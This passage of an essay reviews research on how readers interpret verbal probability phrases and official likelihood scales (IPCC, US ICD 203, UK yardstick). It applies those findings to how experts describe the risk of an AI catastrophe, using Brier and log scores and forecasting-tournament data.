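A rival explanation to the worry effect is that readers consider why the speaker hedged. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert point out that people often use probability words to be polite. "Possibly" expresses doubt in "it is possibly going to snow tomorrow", but in "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you" it softens the criticism, and the listener can tell that the speaker is fairly sure. They cite a study of American English speakers in which 39% of probability terms served this kind of social purpose. On their account, worse news gives a speaker more reason to be tactful, so listeners are more likely to interpret "possibly" as tact and conclude that the real probability is high.

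They tested this on 810 French adults, who imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon and, separately, from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so base rates should not have made much difference. For each condition, people rated how well each of ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. At the end, they said whether they thought the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully.

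The best-matching probability averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia, so the severity effect appeared. For deafness, 60% of people thought the doctor was being tactful, compared with 17% for insomnia. People who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness gave it an average probability of 74%, while those who thought the doctor was unsure gave it 55%. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave insomnia 57% and deafness 56%, so the severity effect disappeared for them, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert had predicted.

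This is good evidence that tact matters, but it does not prove that tact causes the higher readings. People answered the question about the doctor's motive last, so some who had already given a high probability may have picked tact to justify it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also tested only one word, and they left out 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness. The severity effect was modest, moving the average by eight percentage points, while individual readings for the same condition had a standard deviation of more than 30 points.

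Other listeners may suspect the speaker of exaggerating. Patt and Schrag gave 152 science students in Boston a questionnaire about either a devastating hurricane or a few early snow flurries. Half of the students played television forecasters and chose a phrase to describe a 10% chance of their event. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but more students chose stronger terms, such as "medium likelihood" or "likely", for the hurricane. The other half played viewers who heard that their event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a range of probabilities for it. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries.

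Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the chance of terrible events, and that listeners expect this and adjust for it. When both do so, the listener ends up with roughly the probability the speaker had in mind. But if the speaker has not exaggerated, a listener who adjusts for exaggeration will underestimate the danger.

The forecasters' half of this experiment is more convincing than the viewers' half. All the forecasters worked from the same 10%, so the event must have affected their choice of words. But the viewers may have given the hurricane a lower probability simply because they thought a hurricane hitting Boston was rarer than snow in September. Patt and Schrag did not match the base rates of their two events, whereas Bonnefon and Villejoubert roughly did so by choosing insomnia and deafness.

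Listeners revise a speaker's risk words upwards according to the tact account, and downwards according to the exaggeration account. The two accounts are compatible, because a patient may expect a family doctor to be gentle while a television viewer may expect a forecaster to be dramatic. How a listener interprets a risk word therefore depends on the speaker's reputation with that listener.

### Directionality

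Two phrases can convey the same probability but leave different impressions. "There is a small chance of rain" and "rain is unlikely" could both describe a 10% chance, but the first draws attention to the rain and the second to its absence. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

The psychologist Teigen (2025) described an early demonstration in a lecture. He asked people to compare two forecasts. Forecaster A said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and forecaster B said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of people thought B had the higher probability in mind, perhaps about 70%. Teigen then told a second group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. This time two-thirds chose A.

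If the forecasters meant what the first group thought they meant, people who preferred A chose the worse forecast, because giving 70% to something that happens is better than giving it 50%. They preferred A because "possible" is a positive phrase that draws attention to the chance of the event happening, so A seemed closer to being right.

In 1995 Teigen and his colleague Brun turned the idea into a test, in which people complete a sentence that contains the phrase. People will naturally finish "There is a chance that AI will kill everyone, because..." with a reason why it might, and "It is unlikely that AI will kill everyone, because..." with a reason why it won't. Two experts who both put the risk at 10% could therefore start an audience thinking about opposite outcomes if they chose different phrases. "Not zero" contains a negative word, but that word negates the absence of risk, so the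 phrase probably directs attention to the catastrophe. Bloomberg's answer that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high, directs attention first to why it won't happen and then to why it might.

Directionality may also affect what happens when several experts say the same thing. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) discusses earlier work by Mislavsky and Gaertig, who found that people combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. If two advisers both call an event "rather unlikely", people tend to judge it even less likely than either adviser's words suggested, and two "rather likely" forecasts lead them to raise their estimates. Two numerical forecasts have a weaker effect. Suppose three heads of AI companies each put the risk of a catastrophe at 20%. If they all say "20%", a listener's estimate will probably end up near 20%. If they all say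 "unlikely", it may end up well below 20%, even though none of the three has given any new information.

This may not happen with every low phrase. Mislavsky and Gaertig used only "likely" and "unlikely", modified by words such as "rather" and "quite". As *Combining verbal forecasts* points out, those phrases differ in direction as well as level, so the experiments could not separate the two. Three experts who each say there is "a small chance" might not lower a listener's estimate the way three who say "unlikely" would.

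### Applying the findings to AI catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have tested how people read "not zero", "very low" or "a serious possibility" when the event is an AI catastrophe. The existing experiments cover topics such as insomnia, skin cancer, snow and oil prices, all far less serious than human extinction.

The findings don't clearly predict whether readers will overestimate or underestimate the probability a speaker meant. Worry and the suspicion that the speaker is being tactful should raise their estimates, while the lack of precedent and the suspicion that the speaker is exaggerating should lower them. Weber and Hilton found that estimates fell for life-threatening illnesses. This is a strong reason to doubt a simple version of the severity effect, in which people would read phrases about extinction as very high probabilities because nothing is more severe.

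The tact account also needs adjustment, because a doctor softens bad news to spare the patient, whereas an AI researcher who warns the public is in as much danger as everyone else. But Bonnefon and Villejoubert's theory also covers speakers who protect their own standing, which is close to what Coxon alleges when he writes that AI executives choose phrases that sound sensible. A listener who believes Coxon has reason to interpret an executive's "not zero" as a polite version of a much larger number, while someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful has reason to discount it almost entirely.

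People will probably interpret the same phrase about AI risk in widely different ways. Their interpretations depend partly on base rates and guesses about motive, and people disagree about both far more for AI than for the weather. There is no reason to expect these disagreements to cancel out.

People may react especially differently to "not zero". Patt and Schrag cite research by Kahneman and Tversky which found that a change from 0 to 1% affects people much more than a change from 36 to 37%. Patt and Schrag add that when probabilities are very small, people tend to regard the event as impossible below some threshold and to take precautions above it, sometimes more than the risk justifies. When Ibrahim says that the risk of extinction is "not zero", some listeners who had never considered the possibility may become alarmed, while others may take the phrase as a formality and go on ignoring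 the risk.

### Probabilities below 1%

Many people who call the risk of AI catastrophe "very low" may mean a probability well below 1%. The superforecasters in the study that the Irish Times reported put the probability of extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. Even small differences between such probabilities matter when the event could kill everyone.

Suppose an AI company says the chance that its new model will kill all humans is "very low". One reader takes this to mean 1 in 20, which is an ordinary reading, since 5% was the median answer for "highly unlikely" in Kucharski's quiz. Another reader, used to engineering standards, takes it to mean 1 in 100,000. Multiplying each probability by the about 8 billion people who would die gives an expected death toll of about 400 million for the first reader and 80,000 for the second.

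| Reading of "very low" | As a percentage | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 400 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 80,000 |

Expected deaths are a way of comparing risks. They are not a forecast of how many people will die, because on these assumptions the model kills either everyone or nobody. The first reader thinks the risk is 5,000 times as large as the second reader does. A $100 billion safety measure that halved the risk would cost $500 per expected life saved on the first reading and $2.5 million on the second.

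This disagreement would barely show up in most research on probability phrases, because the two readings are less than five points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. Both could fall within the 10 points that Wark allowed for a consensus.

The answer formats in other studies have the same weakness. The lowest probability Bonnefon and Villejoubert offered was 10%. Patt and Schrag's lowest option was "less than 1%", which groups someone who means 0.9% with someone who means one in a billion. Vogel and colleagues included only studies with answers from 0 to 100%, or from 0 to 1. Kucharski's respondents could choose any number from 0 to 100, but more than half of their answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in a five. People who answer like that are unlikely to type 0.0001, even if they mean one in a million.

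Careless answers also inflate the averages for phrases at the bottom of the scale. The meta-analysis found an average of 7% for "impossible", which can't be what people generally take the word to mean. Nobody can answer below 0%, so every mistake pushes the average up. If 93 people in a hundred answer 0% and seven misread the question and answer 100%, the average is 7%. Kucharski noticed that some people may have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and he removed extreme outliers from his own analysis for this reason. Errors this large would hide any difference between 1% and one in a million.

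The same caution applies to the finding that people overestimate low probabilities expressed in words. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), reports this from tests of the official scale that climate scientists use. The finding may well hold for a phrase that means 5%. But people who hear "very low" from someone who means one in a million won't necessarily overestimate the risk by a similar amount, and they could be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

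In the 1997 study of catastrophic hazards, people saw probabilities as small as 1 in 100,000 and said how large each one seemed. The study therefore doesn't show which numbers people infer from words.

An experiment on AI risk phrases could avoid most of these problems by asking for answers in the form "1 in how many?" Researchers could tell some participants that an AI system has a "very low" chance of causing a day-long power cut, and others that it has a "very low" chance of killing all humans. They could ask beforehand how likely each participant thinks the event is, to measure the effect of base rates. They could also ask half of the participants about the speaker's motives before asking for a probability, and the other half after. This would help show whether people who suspect the speaker of tact raise their estimates because of it, or only cite tact afterwards to explain them.

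## Word scales with defined ranges, and formats that mix words and numbers

An organisation that wants everyone to read "very unlikely" the same way can publish a word scale that gives each phrase a numerical range, as Kent's chart did. The writer estimates a probability, finds the range that contains it and uses the matching phrase. A reader who knows the scale can recover the range but not the estimate. On the scale that American intelligence agencies use, "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, so an analyst who estimates 22% and one who estimates 43% will both write "unlikely".

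### Three official scales

The best-known scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version below. American intelligence analysts must use the terms in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also known as ICD 203. British intelligence analysts use the probability yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*.

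| IPCC | US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK probability yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% |
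| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, so it includes all of "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". Many readers will nevertheless take "unlikely" to exclude a probability such as 5%, because they assume that an author who believed 5% would have written "very unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also call the boundaries "fuzzy", which gives authors some freedom near the edges.

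The American ranges don't overlap, but each begins where the previous one ends. An analyst whose estimate rises from 19% to 21% therefore has to change "very unlikely" to "unlikely", although intelligence is rarely precise enough to justify the distinction. The British yardstick has gaps of about five points between most of its ranges, so an analyst whose estimate is 7% must round up or down. It also has no phrase for exactly even odds.

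The scales also define the same words differently. "Very unlikely" means at most 10% in an IPCC climate report and 5 to 20% in an American intelligence report. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophic harm from AI would be "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" on the American one and "highly unlikely" on the one British analysts use. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that such scales vary greatly between organisations and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

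The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. "Very low confidence" in a finding means that the support for it is weak, not that the event is improbable. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Even professionals don't always use their own scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief complains that ICD 203 is "restrictive and cumbersome" and that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, by which he means less than 30% of the time. The scale doesn't include "quite unlikely", and its range for "unlikely" goes up to 45%.

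### Whether readers follow the definitions

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors meant by each, along with the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table. The other two groups saw a range printed beside every phrase, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one.

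The volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's official range 53% of the time when the ranges weren't printed in the text, and 41% of the time when they were. The median reading of "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%, was 33% without a printed range and 17% with one. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%, though the IPCC defines it as more than 90%. Letting volunteers open a table of the ranges helped only slightly.

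The results for the "unlikely" phrases may exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences that used them contained a second negative (for example, it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent). A reader who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number even if they understood "very unlikely".

Most of the same researchers then repeated the test with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages (Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw the range beside each phrase. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%,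 according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. For the most extreme phrases, printing the range doubled the share of answers that fit the IPCC's definitions.

An official scale may also work less well when translated. *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's ranges and varied more among themselves.

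Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), ran a similar experiment on the American scale. They recruited 924 people, about half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw the words alone. A second could click a link to the full table, and a third could hover over the phrase to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

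Wintle and colleagues measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one by dividing the part the two ranges shared by the total span they covered together. Someone who thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15% shared 10 points with the official 5 to 20%, out of a total span of 19 points, and scored 53%. The average score was 32% for words alone, 39% for the link, 40% for the mouse-over and 66% for brackets.

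This measure penalises precision. A reader who answers 10 to 15% is entirely within the official range but scores only 33%. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed the data in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, measuring what share of each reader's range lay inside the official one. The scores rose, but brackets still scored highest.

Mandel and Irwin also ran their own experiment, with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, and added a format the earlier studies had left out. Everyone first saw NATO's five-grade scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" 60 to 90%. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. Some saw only a word, some a word with its range, and some only the range.

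The table below compares how often people's best estimates fell inside the official range. Comparing formats within a study is more informative than comparing results across studies, because the studies used different scales, sentences and participants. The 2014 figures are those that Wintle and colleagues quote.

| Study | Words alone | Words, with the scale available separately | Words with the range beside them | Range alone |
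|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2009 | 47% (two groups combined) | 47% (two groups combined) | 59% | not tested |
| Budescu and colleagues, 2014 | not tested | 27% | 40% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues | 59% | 64–65% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

A glossary helps little, mostly because people rarely look at it. In the 2014 study, readers opened the table about one in eight times they could have. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 47% of those given a link to the table clicked on it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements. Even among people who opened the table, the average overlap was only 44%, compared with 66% for brackets. A newspaper reader who sees one quoted sentence about AI risk is even less likely to look for a table in the original report.

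Putting a range beside the word works much better, but the word seems to add nothing. Mandel and Irwin found no significant difference in agreement between people who saw both and people who saw only the range. Among people who saw only words, the median readings of "unlikely" and "likely" were almost the same, both close to 50%. Almost a quarter of them answered exactly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw a word with its range and 3% of those who saw the range alone. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people may be unable to turn a probability word into a number. The forecast's wording may also have contributed, since it was about "half" of the civilians and a confused reader could have turned that into 50%.

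These tests were easy for people who saw a range, because the researchers asked what the author meant and the answer was printed in the sentence. The tests therefore show that readers can recognise the author's estimate, but not that they will believe it, remember it a week later or use it in a decision. Surprisingly, almost a third of the people in Mandel and Irwin's experiment who could see the range still gave a best estimate outside it.

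Organisations still keep choosing words. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. They also cite several studies in which speakers preferred to give probabilities in words but listeners preferred numbers. Some resistance to numbers may fade with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its phrases from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members objected at first that readers would think someone had calculated the figures scientifically, but the members got used to the numbers.

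Communicators may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Trust fell only a little, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to publish numbers, but the experiments were about uncertain facts, such as migration figures, not forecasts. A range around a migration figure comes from a known method of counting. Someone who hears that the risk of human extinction is 10% may well ask where the figure came from, and trust the speaker less if the answer is a gut feeling.

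### Borrowing the climate panel's terms for AI risk

In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in public writing. He argued that climate scientists have faced the same mixture of real disagreement, honest confusion and bad faith, and that shared definitions would help people who are honestly confused. The IPCC has used defined terms in a highly controversial field for decades, revising them over time. He also thought the overlapping ranges would suit AI researchers, who are more likely to believe that something has at least a 66% chance than that its chance is between 56 and 70%.

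He raised the strongest objection himself, which is that AI researchers sometimes need to discuss probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than the IPCC's terms can distinguish. If "virtually certain" means 99 to 100%, there is no separate term for 99.99%. He answered that people should probably use numbers for such estimates. When another participant suggested putting the range in brackets after the word, he agreed that this was often better.

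His exception covers a large part of the debate about AI catastrophe. "Exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's lowest term, means anything from 0 to 1%. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in a million can both use it correctly, though their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The British yardstick also gives both estimates the same term, "remote chance", while the American scale starts at 1% and has no term for one in a million.

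Adding a phrase for each factor of ten would not help much, because readers would have to learn phrases for one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 that nobody uses that way now. Budescu's advice to the IPCC, which is to move the boundaries to match what the public already understands by the words, would make the problem worse. The terms at the bottom of the scale would become even wider, because the public reads "very unlikely" more broadly than the IPCC does. His evidence for the change is good, though. A scale built from Americans' everyday readings fit about 40% of British and Australian readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's scale.

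Governments distinguish between risks below 1%. According to a description of Britain's National Security Risk Assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally include a risk if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. The superforecasters mentioned earlier put the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or five times the British threshold. The IPCC's term for 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", and few officials would plan for a risk described that way.

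AI safety writers would also have to decide whether to adopt the IPCC's rules about when to use the terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally reserve likelihood terms for findings that authors hold with high confidence. When evidence is limited and experts disagree, they tell authors to say so and give no likelihood. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The AI researchers in the survey that Hanania cites disagree so widely that an IPCC author would probably have to report "limited evidence" and "low agreement" on the risk of AI catastrophe. Ibrahim and Hassabis do something close to this when they decline to give a number.

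A writer who borrowed "unlikely" from the IPCC without these rules could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the estimate rests on the kind of evidence climate scientists have. But Mastrandrea and colleagues particularly want authors to report on improbable outcomes that would be severe or irreversible, with numbers where possible. They also prefer a plain probability range to the defined terms whenever authors have enough information to give one. Their guidance supports explaining that the evidence is too weak for a likelihood, or giving a supported range, but not writing only "very unlikely".

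### Ranges

A speaker who dislikes the precision of "12%" can say "5 to 20%". Budescu and colleagues recommended in 2009 that authors adjust the width of the range to the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". In their experiment, volunteers who saw the IPCC's full range for "very likely" gave ranges that averaged 23 points wide, while those who saw a narrower one gave ranges that averaged 11 points.

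A range still needs an explanation. Hinton's 10 to 20% could mean that his estimate varies from day to day, that he thinks more research would move it somewhere within those limits, or that he is rounding an estimate of about 15%. It could also summarize what his colleagues believe. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to explain what determines the outer limits, and one extra sentence would usually be enough.

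Ranges that start at zero can also make readers overestimate a small risk. Mandel and Irwin treat the midpoint as the natural way to reduce a range to one number, which is reasonable for 60 to 90%. But the midpoint of 0 to 1% is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. If the speaker believes the risk is 1 in a million, a reader who takes the midpoint overestimates it by a factor of 5,000. The speaker can avoid this by giving both ends as odds, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million".

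Defining a range for a probability word can't make up for a vague description of the event. The volunteers in 2009 gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the most extreme hot and cold days than in one about a sea-level rise of four metres. Budescu and colleagues thought this might be because people can disagree about which days count as extreme, though the sentences differed in other ways too. People can disagree far more about what counts as "doom" than about what counts as "the most extreme hot nights".

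### Conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another happens. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors judge causes and effects separately, because experts can be unsure whether a cause will occur and still be fairly sure what would follow. A forecast of AI catastrophe can be divided in the same way. If A is the arrival of superintelligence within ten years and C is human extinction within the same period, then

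P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

Suppose two researchers both think extinction is very unlikely without superintelligence, so the last term is close to zero. One gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other gives it a 15% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 12%, but they disagree widely about both probabilities. If a company announced a system that was clearly superintelligent, the first researcher's estimate would rise to 15% and the second's to 80%. A government that had heard only "12%" from each of them would be unprepared for that gap.

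Conditional estimates also suit people who think the outcome depends on policy. Turner could have given one probability of catastrophe if companies slow their largest training runs and another if they don't. Readers would then have known how much he thought slowing down would help.

The format has two weaknesses. Someone who gives only P(C given A) has not said how likely a catastrophe is, and a hurried journalist may report the 80% without the "if", just as some got Hubinger's deadline wrong. The format also works only if the speaker says how likely the second step is. The UK government gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of wording for analysts to avoid, because it implies a judgement without making it clear.

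### Comparisons with known risks

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Amodei, Hassabis and Ibrahim signed it. Hassabis and Ibrahim both decline to give a percentage, so they probably would not have signed a statement that included one.

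The statement compares priorities, not probabilities, and many readers may miss the difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people in the next decade and a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 3 million for the pandemic and 8 million for AI, so this person could sign the statement while believing that the pandemic is 300 times as likely. Someone who puts AI extinction at 50% could sign it too. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about how likely the signatories think extinction is, but they do learn how seriously the signatories want governments to take the problem, which may be more useful than a probability phrase to a politician setting a budget.

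A comparison can convey a probability if people agree on how likely the reference risk is. They don't agree about nuclear war, which LeCun chose for his comparison, but they do about coin tosses and dice rolls. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, which is within Hinton's range. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and of twenty in a row about 1 in a million, so coin tosses can distinguish between small risks that would all be called "exceptionally unlikely". The speaker should add that only the size of the chance is similar, because anyone can calculate the odds of twenty heads, whereas the odds of an AI catastrophe are a matter of judgement.

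## What accuracy and decisions lose when a number becomes a word

A reader given a word instead of a number has to guess the number before using it. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and topple Fidel Castro. They agreed that its chance of success was about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the officer who wrote the report expected people to take "fair" as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Nobody knows whether he would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%", but he thought his advisers' estimate was at least 20 percentage points higher than it was.

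### The expected penalty for a wrong probability

Researchers measure this loss with forecasting scores such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a dictator a 60% chance of falling scores 0.16 if he falls and 0.36 if he survives.

Let p be the right probability, meaning the best estimate the evidence allows, and q the probability the reader acts on. The reader's expected Brier score is

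p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is unavoidable because even someone who knows the right probability doesn't know the outcome. The second, (q − p)², is the penalty for using the wrong probability. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), a paper on a forecasting competition, mentions this incentive for honesty as an advantage of the score.

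The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the expected penalty for using q instead of p is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the right probability of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 0.1%. An expert calls it "highly unlikely", and a reader takes that to mean 5%, the median answer in Kucharski's quiz. The Brier penalty is 0.049², or about 0.0024, slightly less than for mistaking a 50% chance for 55%. But the reader's expected death toll is 400 million instead of 8 million, which is fifty times too high. If the expert instead means 5% and the reader understands 0.1%, the Brier penalty is the same, but the expected death toll is fifty times too low.

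| Right probability | Reader's probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.046 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The log score does better here. It penalises both mistakes about the catastrophe much more heavily than the mistake about the even chance, and it penalises the reader who underestimates the danger about three times as heavily as the one who overestimates it.

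How much harm a wrong probability does depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk completely and costs 1% of the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. A reader who believes the risk is 5% when it is really 0.1% buys it and wastes 0.9% of that value. A reader who makes the opposite mistake refuses it and is worse off by 4%. If the precaution cost 10%, both readers would rightly refuse it, and their mistakes would do no harm.

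Averaging these losses over precautions of every price from 0 to 100% of the stake gives (q − p)²/2, half the Brier penalty. The Brier score therefore weights precautions that cost around half the stake as heavily as those that cost around 1%. That makes it a poor guide for extinction risk, since almost any precaution a government would consider costs a tiny fraction of what humanity could lose.

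### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

A defined word scale limits the reader's error. If the right probabilities are spread evenly over a grade of width w, and the reader always assumes the midpoint, the average Brier penalty is w²/12. That is about 0.021 for a scale with two equal grades, 0.009 for three and 0.0017 for seven. Halving the grade width cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the first few extra grades help most.

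This calculation assumes the original numbers were right. If they weren't, rounding can make them more accurate. A forecaster who says 99% when the right probability is 90% has a penalty of 0.0081. On a scale of seven equal grades, 99% becomes 93%, the midpoint of the top grade, and the penalty falls to 0.0009. Many analysts who prefer words think fine distinctions between numbers are meaningless. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading intelligence textbook in which Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

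Friedman and colleagues tested this on data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour of training in probability. Each year it named the top 2% superforecasters.

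Everyone had forecast in numbers. Friedman and colleagues calculated the Brier scores, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its grade on a coarser scale, and calculated the scores again. They used two grades to represent reports that say only "we assess" or "we judge", and three to represent low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried two seven-grade scales, one with equally wide grades and one with ODNI's current definitions, which are narrower at the ends. They averaged each group's scores on each question before testing for significance, because forecasts on the same question aren't independent.

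The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

| Group | Original score | ODNI's seven grades | Seven equal grades | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

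Converting forecasts to a scale with two or three grades greatly reduced accuracy for every group. Using seven grades reduced it very little for most people, although the loss on ODNI's scale was statistically significant in every group. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters".

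The superforecasters' percentage losses look alarming partly because their original scores were so low. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal grades, raises the score to 0.0051, which is almost 13 times as high but still very good. The superforecasters' median loss on the equal scale was 10%, compared with an average of 40%. They did far better on ODNI's scale, whose narrow end grades preserve more of the difference between 2% and 10%.

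Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of grades at which they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. This averaged about six per question, and 42% of the questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster could use about 11 grades, as many as Kent had started with before he settled for five. But their results imply fewer than four for a man of average age and skill who was not a superforecaster. That figure may be too low, because small losses are hard to detect in people who made few forecasts. Kent's five grades therefore look about right for an ordinary forecaster but too coarse for an excellent one.

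People who had received the hour of training or worked in teams could use more grades. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. This counts against excusing Kent's "poets" from using numbers because they are bad at mathematics.

The study probably understates how much forecasts lose when they are put into words. The volunteers never wrote "likely" or "remote", and the calculation assumes a reader who knows the scale perfectly and takes the midpoint of each word's range. Actual readers disagree about what the words mean, which adds to the loss.

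### Whether the result applies to AI catastrophe

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues set aside the easiest forecasts, which volunteers made with near certainty in the last two weeks, and split the rest into three groups by how far ahead they looked. The results were similar in each group, so the findings don't depend on the easiest forecasts. But the researchers acknowledge that the study had no questions that ran for several years, and Hubinger's forecast covers a decade.

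The lack of precedent for an AI catastrophe matters less than it may seem. Many of the tournament's questions also concerned events with no obvious frequency to consult, and replacing the numbers with coarse grades still lost information. Sceptics often doubt that anyone can put a probability on a unique event, but others reply that every event is unique in some way, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note.

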